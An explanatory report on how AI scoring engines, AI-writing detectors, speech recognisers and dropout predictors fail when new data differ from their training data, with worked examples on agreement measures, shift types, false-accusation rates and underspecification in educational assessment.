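# Unpredictable failures of AI systems on data unlike their training data, and how to judge the risk in educational assessment

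## What it means to fail unpredictably on unfamiliar data

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program without writing out its rules. Developers collect examples of a task with the right answers, called training data, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until the program's answers come close to the right ones. The adjusted program is called a model. For a program that marks essays, the training data are essays that people have already scored.

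The model then has to score essays that nobody has scored, and its training only partly determines how it will score them. Its past performance is a good guide if the new essays resemble the old ones. If they differ, it may still do well, or it may fail in ways that the people relying on it could not have foreseen, which is what "unpredictable failure" means here.

### Distributions and held-out data

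A distribution describes how often each kind of input, and each pairing of an input with its correct answer, occurs in a dataset. If 30% of a state's essays are under 200 words and most of those deserve a 2 out of 6, both facts are part of the distribution. Researchers write it as $P(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the correct answer. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting model performance on new data, uses $P^{tr}(X,Y)$ for the training data and $P^{te}(X,Y)$ for the data the model is given afterwards. The new data are in-distribution if the two distributions are the same and out-of-distribution if they differ. The difference is called a distribution shift, and it can be a change in the mix of essays, the share of each score, or the marking standard itself.

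A model's performance on its training data is a poor guide to how good the model is. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, from the University of Edinburgh, points out that a model that fits a straight line never does worse on its training data than one that gives the same answer every time, even if the data are random noise. So developers set aside some examples, called held-out data, and test the finished model on them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

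Testing on held-out examples works for the same reason as an opinion poll. Developers want to know the model's average error on future examples, and the held-out examples are a random sample of them. If a model matches the human score on 70% of 1,000 held-out essays, ordinary sampling theory puts its rate on all further essays from the same source within about three percentage points of 70%, with 95% confidence.

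The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* provides a check on real exams, the state's reading and writing tests, in which a program marks most of the written answers. Each essay gets one score for ideas and another for conventions such as grammar and spelling. For each of eight essay questions, the program's developers tested it on between 376 and 1,207 held-out essays, and later compared it with human markers on a random sample of roughly 30,000 to 42,000. Across the sixteen pairs of results, the share of essays on which the program and people gave the same score never differed by more than 4.3 percentage points between the small test and the large one, and in eleven pairs it differed by less than two. The comparison is imperfect because the large samples also contained the training essays. Results on a few hundred essays were close to those on tens of thousands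 because, for each question, all the essays came from students answering it in the same fortnight.

The polling argument does not cover essays from other sources. Stanford HAI's *Grading on a Curve?* (2020) describes two systems, from Microsoft and Alibaba, that slightly outscored people on a Stanford reading test in 2018. When the researchers Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one irrelevant, confusing sentence to each passage, the systems' scores fell but the human readers' scores did not. Those systems are long out of date, but the linguist Christopher Potts's explanation still applies to any trained model. Outside the test, there is no guarantee that new examples will come from the same kind of data.

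The shift in data can be gradual, and it need not be deliberate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a Google model that predicted flu outbreaks from people's web searches. The model was accurate at first, but by 2013 it was overpredicting flu by a factor of two, apparently because people's search habits had changed, partly in response to changes in Google's own product. A system that copes with one kind of unfamiliar data may also fail on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) found that a language model's success on one out-of-distribution test set did not reliably predict its success on another.

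### How often, on which inputs, in what way

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence that stops being valid once those conditions materially change. For essay scoring, a failure here means a score two or more points away from the one trained human markers would give. Three things can be unknown in advance: how often the system will fail on the new data, which essays it will fail on, and how it will fail (whether the scores will be too high or too low, by how much and why).

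It is sometimes possible to predict how many failures a model will make but not which answers it will get wrong or in which direction. An exam board might set a new essay question every year and mark 1,000 answers with a model trained on earlier questions. People re-mark every answer afterwards, and for five years running they have found about fifty failures a year. The board can reasonably expect about fifty next year. One year the failures were essays written as letters, all marked too low, and the following year they were essays that quoted the source text at length, all marked too high. The board cannot tell from next year's question which essays the model will mismark, so it would have to read all 1,000 to find them. Nor can it correct for the failures by raising or lowering everyone's score, because it does not know whether the marks will be too high or too low.

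Another model might also fail fifty times in 1,000, but always on essays under 100 words. The board could then give the short essays to human markers. The average failure rate would not distinguish this model from the first. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using software tools. Two agents can have the same accuracy even though one always fails on the same few tasks and the other might fail on any of them. They tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which they take to include consistency, robustness and the ability to tell when failure is likely. Essay marking is a narrower job than the tasks they tested, but their finding is a reason not to assume that a more capable model is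 also more predictable.

Failures on unfamiliar data are easy to confuse with random error, which the *Assessment Glossary* of the NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, defines as the part of a score that appears to have no relationship to other variables. For example, a marker might give a 3 on Friday to an essay that would have received a 4 on Monday. Over many essays, such errors largely cancel out. But a model that scores essays written as letters too low will tend to keep doing so, which disadvantages the students who wrote them. The glossary calls this systematic error, though it can look random to someone who has not yet found the feature the essays share.

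Software faults also differ from failures on unfamiliar data. If an upload page cuts off every essay at 500 words, a programmer can find the faulty line and repair it. When a model fails on unfamiliar essays, every line of code may be working as intended. Deliberate attacks are different too, because someone studies the system and builds an input to fool it. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks and study natural variation and incidental faults. That boundary is sensible for exams, where most students are just answering the question, but it blurs when teachers coach a class to write in whatever way earns high scores from the machine.

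### How a scoring engine is built

A scoring engine is a program trained on human-scored answers to predict the score a human would give a new answer. According to the Massachusetts education department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, human scorers must hold a degree, work through a practice set for each question and then score a qualifying set accurately within two attempts. Those who pass score thousands of essays, which go into the automated system. The department tests the system on further essays that people have scored.

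Early engines combined word frequencies with features that developers chose by hand, such as the number of words, sentence length and readability (Ormerod, 2025, *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*). Many modern engines use language models, which learn their own features from the text and are more accurate but harder to interpret. This makes their failures harder to predict. Someone who knows that an engine counts words can guess which essays it will score wrongly, but can't make that kind of guess about a feature nobody has identified.

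The Texas engine, for example, has separate models for every question and, for essays, separate models for ideas and for conventions. Its developers use 70% of the human-scored answers to train the models, 15% for the step that combines them, and the last 15% to evaluate the result. Each essay score combines the outputs of two models, one trained to predict the first human marker's score and the other the second's, much as the state adds up its human markers' scores. In 2024 the developers began with models trained on answers from earlier years' tests. Once human scores arrived from the live exam, they retrained the models on those and rescored every answer, so that the training data would be closer to the data in use and the scores would reflect how students were writing that spring.

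The human score is the standard throughout, but human markers often disagree. On the Texas essays, two trained markers using the same rubric gave the same score between 59.6% and 73.5% of the time, depending on the question and on whether they were judging ideas or conventions. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports 77.1% and 62.2% agreement for two questions from a public essay collection. In a second collection with three markers per essay, all three gave the same score on only 25.9% of essays and three different scores on 20.9%.

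An engine that disagrees with one marker has not necessarily made a mistake. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by defining a "true score" as the average an essay would get if a great many human markers read it. Nobody observes that average directly. An engine trained on many markers' work can come closer to it than a single marker does, which probably helps explain why engines often agree with human scores better than people agree with each other. But that does not make the engine the better judge of an essay unlike any those markers scored.

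### Three measures of agreement

Testing programmes report the match between engine and human marker with three numbers. Here are ten invented essays, scored from 1 to 6.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human marker | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Engine | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Squared gap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

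**Exact agreement** is the share of essays to which both give the same score. Here it is six out of ten, or 60%. It counts small and large disagreements the same, and it can look high just because most essays get the same middling score.

**Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK)** corrects for both problems. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of earlier studies, found it to be the most common measure in the field. The formula is

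$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that got $i$ from the human and $j$ from the engine, and $E_{ij}$ is the number to expect if the two had handed out their scores independently. (Published versions also divide each squared gap by a constant, which cancels.) The squares in the table add up to 7, an average of 0.7 per essay. For the chance figure, pair each of the ten human scores with each of the ten engine scores. The average squared gap over those 100 pairs is 2.1. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.7/2.1, or 0.67. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.

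**Standardised mean difference (SMD)** shows whether the engine is more generous or harsher overall than the human raters. The engine's average score is 3.1 and the human average is 3.0, a difference of 0.1. The two sets of scores have variances of 1.2 and 0.89, so the pooled standard deviation (the square root of the average variance) is 1.02. Dividing 0.1 by 1.02 gives an SMD of 0.10.

Casabianca and colleagues list the usual rules of thumb: a QWK of at least 0.70, no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human markers, and an SMD smaller than 0.15. By those rules the invented engine narrowly fails on QWK and passes on SMD. Ten essays are far too few to judge a real engine, but they are enough to show how one score can affect these measures. If the engine had given essay J a 4 instead of a 3, closer to the human's 5, exact agreement would stay at 60% and QWK would rise to 0.82. But the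 SMD would rise to 0.19, over the limit, because the low score for J had been offsetting the high ones for B, D and G.

A scoring engine can also do well on all the usual measures and still predict the true score poorly. Casabianca and colleagues mention one test question with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01 on which the engine's scores reduced the squared error by only a quarter compared with giving every answer the average mark. This is a single case, and they do not explain it.

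### When a use is high-stakes

NCME calls a test high-stakes when its results have important, direct consequences for individuals, programmes or institutions, and low-stakes when the consequences are minor or indirect. The stakes depend on how a score is used, so the same scoring engine can have both high-stakes and low-stakes uses. If it marks a practice essay two points too low, the student gets some bad advice and can ignore it, but with the same error in a final exam, the student may lose a university place or a visa. CSET advises that machine learning suits settings where new data keep correcting the model and no single decision has serious consequences. A final exam is a poor fit for at least the second condition.

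The effect of a scoring error also depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 3, the engine in the table changes one of the ten results, passing B when the human marker would have failed it. With a pass mark of 4, it changes three results. D and G pass when the human marker would have failed them, and J fails even though the human marker judged it the best of the ten essays.

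## Listing how the new data will differ from the training data

Before an exam, the people running it usually know who will write the essays, on what device, which rubric will apply, and what students will gain from a high score. The first step in judging a scoring engine is to write down how each of these differs from the conditions that produced the training data. For some differences, it is possible to calculate in advance how much accuracy will fall, but for others, people have to mark some of the new essays first.

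Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, splits a model's error on new data into two parts. In this report's notation,

$$R^{te}(f) = R^{tr}(f) + \Delta(f)$$

where $f$ is the model, $R^{tr}$ is its average error on data like the training data, $R^{te}$ is its average error on the new data, and $\Delta$ is the price of moving from one to the other. A held-out test measures only $R^{tr}$. Any estimate of $\Delta$ needs an assumption about how the new data relate to the old. Without one, a model could be right on every example its developers ever saw and wrong on everything else.

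### Three kinds of shift

The usual assumptions come from two ways of splitting up a distribution:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

For essays, $P(X)$ is the mix of essays that students hand in. $P(Y \mid X)$ is the chance that each score is correct for a particular essay, which isn't certain because good markers disagree. $P(Y)$ is the share of essays that deserve each score, and $P(X \mid Y)$ is the mix of essays that deserve a given score. Each kind of shift changes one of these distributions.

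| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | More students write in their second language, but any given essay deserves the score it always did |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | Fewer essays deserve a 5, but those that do look like earlier 5s |
| Concept shift | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Nothing in particular | A new rubric gives the same essay a different score |

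Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review for safety engineers, define concept shift more strictly than Zhao does, requiring the mix of inputs to stay the same. Zhao's definition suits exams better, since a new rubric often comes with new essay questions. Hodge and colleagues also illustrate label shift with an extreme case, the appearance of a class that was absent from the training data. A detector trained to sort texts into "human" and "machine" has no correct label for an essay that a student drafted and a chatbot revised.

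### A different mix of students

Suppose an engine gives the same score as a human marker on 90% of essays from group A, who grew up speaking English, and on 70% of essays from group B, who learned it later. In the training data, 95% of the essays come from group A. Overall agreement is the average of the two rates, weighted by the size of the groups:

$$0.95 \times 90\% + 0.05 \times 70\% = 89\%$$

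A college then uses the engine on applicants who are split evenly between the groups:

$$0.50 \times 90\% + 0.50 \times 70\% = 80\%$$

The engine and the marking standard are the same. Agreement fell by nine points because the college has ten times the share of students whose essays the engine marks less well.

The forecast of 80% assumes that agreement within each group stays the same. That assumption fails if the group B essays in the training data came from students with ten years of English and the college's applicants have had two. The forecast also requires an accurate measurement of the 70%, which is impossible if the held-out sample contains no group B essays. In a sample of 1,000 essays, only 50 would come from group B, so the margin of error on the 70% is about 13 points either way. This gives the college's forecast a margin of about six points either way, compared with two for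 the original 89%.

Small changes in the mix of students do little harm. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Spring 2025 MCAS Tests* (2025) reports enrolment in the grades that take the state's school tests, known as MCAS. English learners rose from 46,863 of 505,513 students (9.3%) in 2019 to 62,452 of 479,539 (13.0%) in 2025. If they were group B, with the invented agreement rates above, this change would have lowered the engine's overall agreement rate by less than one percentage point. A move to a different population is a bigger risk than slow drift within the same one.

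### A different share of machine-written essays

An AI-writing detector is a program that judges whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Suppose one flags 90% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones. Two colleges each run it on 10,000 essays.

| | College 1: 30% machine-written | College 2: 3% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written essays | 3,000 | 300 |
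| Of these, flagged | 2,700 | 270 |
| Human essays | 7,000 | 9,700 |
| Of these, flagged | 140 | 194 |
| Share of accusations that are right | 95% | 58% |

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the essays is machine-written, the detector catches a share $d$ of those, and it wrongly flags a share $a$ of the rest, then

$$\text{share of accusations that are right} = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + a\,(1-\pi)}$$

When about 2.2% of submissions are machine-written, half of the accusations based on this detector are wrong. The share of wrong accusations is highest at colleges where most students are honest, even though the detector works just as well there as elsewhere.

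This example shows why the choice of assumption matters. The chance that a flagged essay is machine-written fell from 95% to 58%, so $P(Y \mid X)$ changed, whereas covariate shift assumes it stays the same. Someone who thought the second college just had "a different mix of essays" would have kept using the 95% figure. A rule of thumb is to ask whether $X$ or $Y$ came first. An essay exists before its score, and the marker responds to what is on the page, so a change in who writes essays need not change how markers score a given one. But the decision to use a chatbot comes before the text and affects what it looks like. If fewer students use one, a suspicious-looking text is more likely to be the student's own work.

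### A different rubric

Suppose an engine agrees with human markers on 85% of history essays. The exam board then changes the rubric so that no essay can get more than 3 out of 6 unless it discusses the sources provided. The students and essay questions stay the same, and the engine still scores every essay as it would have under the old rubric. How often will it agree with markers who use the new one?

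Even if the board knew that the correct score had changed for exactly 20% of essays, it could not predict how often the engine would agree with the new scores. If the engine had scored all of those essays correctly under the old rubric, agreement drops from 85% to 65%. If they include every essay it used to get wrong, and the new correct score for each of those is the one the engine gave, agreement rises to 95%. In practice, the board can learn the 20% figure only by having people mark a sample under the new rubric, and it can then compare their scores with the engine's directly. Unmarked essays would not help, because they look the same as last year's.

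The board announces changes to the rubric, but the marking standard can also change while the written rubric stays the same, because the board hires a more lenient team of markers or trains the existing team differently.

### What someone has to know to make a forecast

An exam board can forecast the effect of a new mix of students if it has entry figures for the coming exam and enough human-marked essays from each group. The share of machine-written essays is harder to estimate, because entry figures don't show which students will use chatbots. The board also needs a reason to think that machine-written essays still look the way they did when the detector was trained, and a new language model can suddenly make that assumption unsafe. Of these changes, the board knows about rubric changes earliest, because it makes them, but their effect is the hardest to forecast.

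Zhao says the most common mistake is to name a type of shift without checking whether it is plausible that the part assumed to be stable really is. Naming the shift makes a calculation possible, but the result is only as reliable as that assumption. Real changes also tend to happen together. If a government starts accepting an English test for visas, the test will attract different candidates, more of them will have a reason to cheat, and the test's owner may revise the marking standard at the same time.

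### AI-writing detectors on unfamiliar writing

Tests of AI-text detectors provide some of the clearest measurements of what happens when new data differ from the training data in several ways at once. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to tell human text from machine text. They trained a separate detector on each of four public collections and tested each detector on all four. One collection consists of peer reviews of scientific papers. MAGE has ten kinds of text and the output of 27 language models, FAID has student theses and paper abstracts, and MIRAGE has five kinds of text and the output of 17 language models. The figures below are the share of machine-written texts each detector caught when set to flag 1% of the human-written ones.

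| Trained on | Tested on peer reviews | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

Most of the moves to a different collection were disastrous, but it would have been hard to guess which. The detector trained on theses and abstracts did well on peer reviews, yet the one trained on peer reviews caught only a third of the machine-written theses and abstracts. The MIRAGE detector did better on peer reviews than on its own kind of data. The MAGE detector caught only 3.8% of machine text in FAID, but 89.6% in a fifth collection, made up of early ChatGPT answers to questions on subjects such as finance and medicine. That is more than it caught in text like its training data, so $\Delta$ can be negative.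 An ordinary held-out test would produce only the scores on the diagonal, and none of these results could be predicted from those.

Collections differ in both subject matter and the language models used. To separate these effects, Shen and colleagues trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and tested them on the tenth, keeping the language models the same. On average, the detectors caught 58.8% of machine texts, compared with 80.1% in the ordinary test. Detection rates ranged from 27.4% on news articles to 86.6% on posts from an online debating forum.

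Even these figures overstate how well the detectors would work in a school that has no texts from the new source known to be human. Such texts are needed to hold false alarms at 1%, and without them the school has to rely on the detector's stated probabilities. Shen and colleagues pooled 10,000 texts from the ten experiments, half of them human, and found that the detector gave its verdict a probability of at least 95% on 99.4% of them. Only 69% of those verdicts were right. The detector labelled 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts (60.4%) as machine-written with near-certainty, and these account for nearly all of its confident mistakes.

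If the detector flagged 60.4% of the 9,700 human essays at the invented college, where 3% of essays are machine-written, it would make about 5,860 false accusations. Even if it also caught all 300 machine-written essays, fewer than one accusation in twenty would be right. The experiment used news articles and restaurant reviews rather than student essays, so a school shouldn't expect this exact rate. But the earlier calculation held the false-alarm rate at 2% while the share of machine-written essays changed, and the experiment shows that this assumption can be badly wrong when the kind of writing changes too.

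In one of the study's comparisons, switching from academic texts to essays lowered a detector's accuracy much more than switching to unfamiliar language models. The detector was trained on theses and abstracts, and in this version it had to choose between human, machine and mixed authorship. It correctly classified 93.7% of texts like its training data and 92.7% of academic texts from three unfamiliar families of language models. On essays for IELTS, an English test for people who want to study or work abroad, its accuracy was 72.7%, even though the machine-written essays came from familiar language models. When those essays came from unfamiliar language models, its accuracy was 67.7%.

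The IELTS essays differ from theses in length, subject and style as well as in who wrote them, so we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the writers' using a second language. An accuracy figure also combines false accusations with missed machine texts. The best-known evidence on false accusations against second-language writers comes from an older study, *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*. Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors of the time on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, another English test. On average, the detectors flagged about 61% of these essays as machine-written, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. When ChatGPT reworded the TOEFL essays with a richer vocabulary, the rate fell to about 12%. Those detectors relied heavily on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language tend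 to choose common words. Present-day detectors work differently and may have different weaknesses, so the 61% figure is not an estimate of their error rate. A school with many second-language writers would still want a current false-accusation rate for those writers before accusing anyone.

A few examples from the new source help, but how much they help also varies. Shen and colleagues gave a specially prepared version of their detector ten human and ten machine texts from the unfamiliar kind of writing. The average share of machine texts caught rose from 58.8% to 62.5%, and to 69.0% when they combined the adapted detector with the original. On one of the ten kinds of text, the combination did slightly worse than the original. On the IELTS essays with familiar language models, by contrast, extra training on sample essays raised accuracy from 72.7% to 91.5%.

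### Unfamiliar accents

An automated speaking test usually has a speech recogniser that turns the recording into text and a scoring model that grades the text along with features such as pace and pauses. If the recogniser transcribes words incorrectly because of a candidate's accent, the scoring model grades words the candidate did not say.

*Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested the first stage, speech recognition, by running recordings of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the recognisers got 35 of every 100 words wrong for the Black speakers and 19 for the white speakers. The gap was just as large when speakers from both groups used identical phrases, so the cause was pronunciation, not word choice. The comparison of identical phrases is about as close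 to pure covariate shift as real data come, because the correct transcript is the same and only the sound differs. Recognisers have since improved, so these error rates are out of date, but a test provider still needs to measure errors for each accent separately to know whether the gap has closed.

Accents can also cause errors at the scoring stage. Gillani, Eynon and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education*, mention a system that screened people for neurological disorders from their speech and was more accurate for speakers of one dialect of Canadian English. A long pause or a dropped consonant may be a symptom in one dialect and normal in another. When a language test provider opens a centre in a new country, nearly every candidate there may have the same unfamiliar accent, so a fault that did not show in the worldwide average can affect almost all of them.

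### Dropout and grade predictions in a new place or year

Early-warning systems use records such as attendance, grades and disciplinary actions to predict which students will fail a course or drop out. Small school districts often have too few past students to train one. Gillani and colleagues describe districts that instead borrow data or an already trained model from larger districts.

A borrowed model can rank students sensibly and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose it comes from a district where 20% of students drop out, and it gives a student in the new district a 50% risk. In the new district only 5% drop out. If future dropouts look alike in both places, which is the label-shift assumption, the correction is to multiply the student's odds by the ratio of the two districts' odds:

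$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.05/0.95}{0.20/0.80} \approx 0.21$$

Odds of 0.21 are a probability of about 17%. Gillani and colleagues point out that schools struggle to decide at what risk to step in, whether 20%, 51% or 90%. A school that steps in at 20% would do so under the borrowed figure but not under the corrected one. The correction is reliable only if its assumption holds. If one district records a late bus as an absence and the other doesn't, ten absences mean different things in the two districts, and adjusting for the dropout rate won't fix that.

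The pandemic caused a similar change over time. In Massachusetts, the share of students in grades 3–8 who met the state's expectations in English fell from 52% in 2019 to 42% in 2025. In tenth-grade mathematics, it fell from 59% to 45%. A model trained on pass rates from before 2020 would have predicted too many passes in every year since. Absence records also changed meaning when lessons moved online, since a student who was logged in might not be taking part.

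The best-known case of grade prediction in the pandemic is from the UK, where the authorities closed schools in 2020 and planned to assign final grades with a statistical model. Gillani and colleagues report that capable students at historically weaker schools were more likely to get marks below those their teachers would have given, and that the authorities eventually dropped the scheme. The model relied on a school's past results to predict its current students' grades. Such predictions can be roughly right for the school's average but badly wrong for its best student in a decade, who is by definition unlike the students in the records.

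Early-warning systems add a complication because they are meant to change the outcome they predict. Gillani and colleagues cite experimental evidence that using them can reduce chronic absence and course failure. A student who gets a warning, receives help and then passes will look like a false alarm in the records. If the developers retrain the model on those records without noting who got help, it will learn that the warning signs are harmless.

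### When test-takers change what they do

In November 2024 Massachusetts voters approved Question 2, which ended the requirement to pass MCAS to graduate from high school. Tenth-graders took the English test the following March. New England Public Media's *Mass. MCAS scores still not back to pre-pandemic levels* (2025) quotes Rob Curtin, the state education department's head of data and assessment, who said more students than in 2024 had left answers blank or "answered a question in an off-topic manner". The report has no counts. The principal of New Bedford High School told The New Bedford Light that some students had written "I don't care".

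The department's press slides, *2025 MCAS and Accountability Results*, report "some evidence of impact from Question 2", which seems about right. The share of tenth-graders meeting expectations in English fell from 57% to 51%, while in grades 3–8, where the vote changed nothing for students, it rose from 39% to 42%. That contrast fits a loss of motivation. The mathematics results are less convincing, because the tenth grade fell by three points but so did the fourth grade, which had never needed the test to graduate. Tenth-grade participation stayed high, at 97% in English and 96% in mathematics, so whatever changed was mostly how students answered rather than whether they took the test.

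For a scoring engine, this changes both the mix of answers and the share that deserve each score. Blank answers are easy to detect with a few lines of ordinary code. A fluent page on the wrong subject is harder to detect if the engine learned from years when nearly everyone was trying to answer the question. The vote came more than four months before the test, so anyone responsible for an engine had time to predict the direction of the change, though not the number of students, and to ask for a trial on off-topic answers.

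Developers also sometimes train a scoring engine on answers from a trial that did not count towards students' grades, and then use it on an exam that does. Students who write three sentences in a trial may write three pages when a university place depends on the result, and some will have had coaching in what the engine scores highly.

Students can also change what they submit to get around a detector. Shen and colleagues tested their MAGE detector on texts from four new sources after another language model had paraphrased every one. Its average accuracy across human and machine texts was 89.2% on familiar data and 68.6% on the paraphrased texts, though some of that drop came from the new sources rather than the paraphrasing. Any student can paraphrase an essay with a chatbot in seconds, and students have more reason to do it when their school takes the detector more seriously.

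### Questions to ask about a new use

Before safety engineers assess a system, they write down the conditions under which it is supposed to work, which they call its operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car that reads traffic signs. If the car is built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the domain, and the developers don't claim the car can read it. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain only a handful of pictures of it. The rare sign is more dangerous because people assume the car can read it. In an essay exam, the equivalent might be an answer written as a dialogue, which the rules allow but almost nobody writes.

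The questions below apply to any new use of a marker, detector or early-warning system. It helps to record beside each answer whether there is a number and where it came from, or who could supply one if there isn't.

1. Which years, places and tasks did the training data come from, and who was left out? Volunteers for a trial are rarely typical, and some groups are expensive to recruit.
2. Who will the system be used on, and in what proportions? For each group, how many held-out examples are there, and how well did the system do on them?
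3. Which inputs do the rules allow that the training data hardly contain?
4. Will the work arrive in the same form? A change from handwriting to typing, or a new microphone, scanner or spelling checker, alters the input even if the students are the same.
5. How common will each correct answer be? For a detector or a warning system, what share of the alarms would be right at that rate?
6. Do the cases behind each answer still look as they did? New writing tools and new language models are the obvious reasons why they might not.
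7. Has anyone changed the rubric, the markers, their training, or the way the outcome gets recorded? If so, who will mark a new sample, and when?
8. What do people gain or lose by the result now, compared with when the training data were collected? What do they know, or think they know, about how the system works?
9. Will people act on the system's output in a way that changes the data it learns from next?
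10. If the system does worse on some students, which ones are they, and what happens to them? Gillani and colleagues suggest asking for evidence of past performance on students from low-income or minority backgrounds, students with disabilities and students with different levels of language proficiency.
11. Which of these answers could change during the year, and whose job is it to notice?

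## Why a good score on held-out data does not settle behaviour elsewhere

A held-out test measures $R^{tr}$, a model's error on data like its training data, but not $\Delta$, the change in that error when the data change. Two models with identical held-out scores can behave very differently on data unlike their training data, so developers cannot measure $\Delta$ for one model and rely on it for another with the same score.

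### A toy essay marker

Suppose we rate every essay from 1 to 5 on the quality of its argument, $A$, and on its length, $L$. In the training data the two ratings are always equal, and the human markers gave each essay that same number as its score, so an essay with an argument of 4 also has a length of 4 and a score of 4. Training might produce a model that scores by length alone, by argument alone, or by the average of the two.

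| Essay | Argument | Length | Length model | Argument model | Averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Held-out | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| New | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

Suppose three essay-scoring models give the correct score to every training essay and every held-out essay. A student then writes a short, brilliant essay, and the models give it a 2, a 5 and a 3.5.

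There are many more models like these. Any model of the form

$$\text{score} = wA + (1-w)L$$

fits the training data, whatever the value of $w$, because $w$ cancels out when $A = L$. The new essay gets $2 + 3w$. Two models with weights $w$ and $w'$ differ by $(w - w')(A - L)$, which is zero on every essay the developers have and grows as argument and length come apart. A million more essays of the same kind would leave $w$ just as uncertain, while a single short, well-argued essay with a human score would settle it.

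The training data also can't show that 5 is the right score for the new essay. That depends on the rubric and the people who apply it, and a board whose rubric rewards full development of each point might prefer 3.5.

Length and quality of argument are never perfectly correlated in real essays, but a few exceptions may not do much to distinguish a model that scores argument from one that scores length. Suppose 1% of essays are short and well argued, and the human score is correct 70% of the time. A held-out set of 500 essays contains about five that are short and well argued. The argument model matches the human marker on three or four of them and the length model on almost none, while the two models give the same scores on the other 495. A difference of three or four essays in 500 is too small to tell the models apart with any confidence.

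### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the general problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models with about the same error on held-out data. These models form the set

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f : R^{tr}(f) \le R^{tr}_{\min} + \varepsilon \,\}$$

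where $R^{tr}_{\min}$ is the lowest error the procedure can reach and $\varepsilon$ is a difference too small to matter. Developers who judge models only by their held-out scores have no reason to prefer one member of the set to another. That is harmless if $\Delta(f)$ is the same for all of them. In the toy case it ranges from nothing to three marks on a single essay.

Underspecification can occur in very simple models too. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of forecasting an epidemic from its first few weeks. In the standard model, each infectious person initially infects $\beta$ others a day and stays infectious for $D$ days. Early cases grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, and early case counts determine only that rate. If it is 0.2 a day, then $\beta$ could be 0.3 with $D$ at 10 days, or 0.7 with $D$ at 2 days. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but the model predicts that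 about 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak with the first pair and about 5% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which the computer's search happened to start.

Underspecification differs from cases in which the training data lead every model to learn the wrong rule. One system for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so the most accurate model on those images had to use it. Every model trained the same way would have the same fault, and testing one would reveal it. When a training procedure is underspecified, the models it produces can have different faults, so a test on unfamiliar data applies only to the model tested.

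### How training settles on one model

Most training algorithms start with random internal numbers, called weights, and adjust them a little after each batch of examples to reduce the error. In the toy case, let the model's score be $aA + bL$, where $a$ and $b$ are the weights. On a training essay where argument and length both equal $x$, the correct score is $x$ and the model's error is $(a + b - 1)x$. The algorithm changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's feature. Both features equal $x$, so $a$ and $b$ always change by the same amount. Training stops when $a + b = 1$, with the difference between $a$ and $b$ unchanged from its random starting value.

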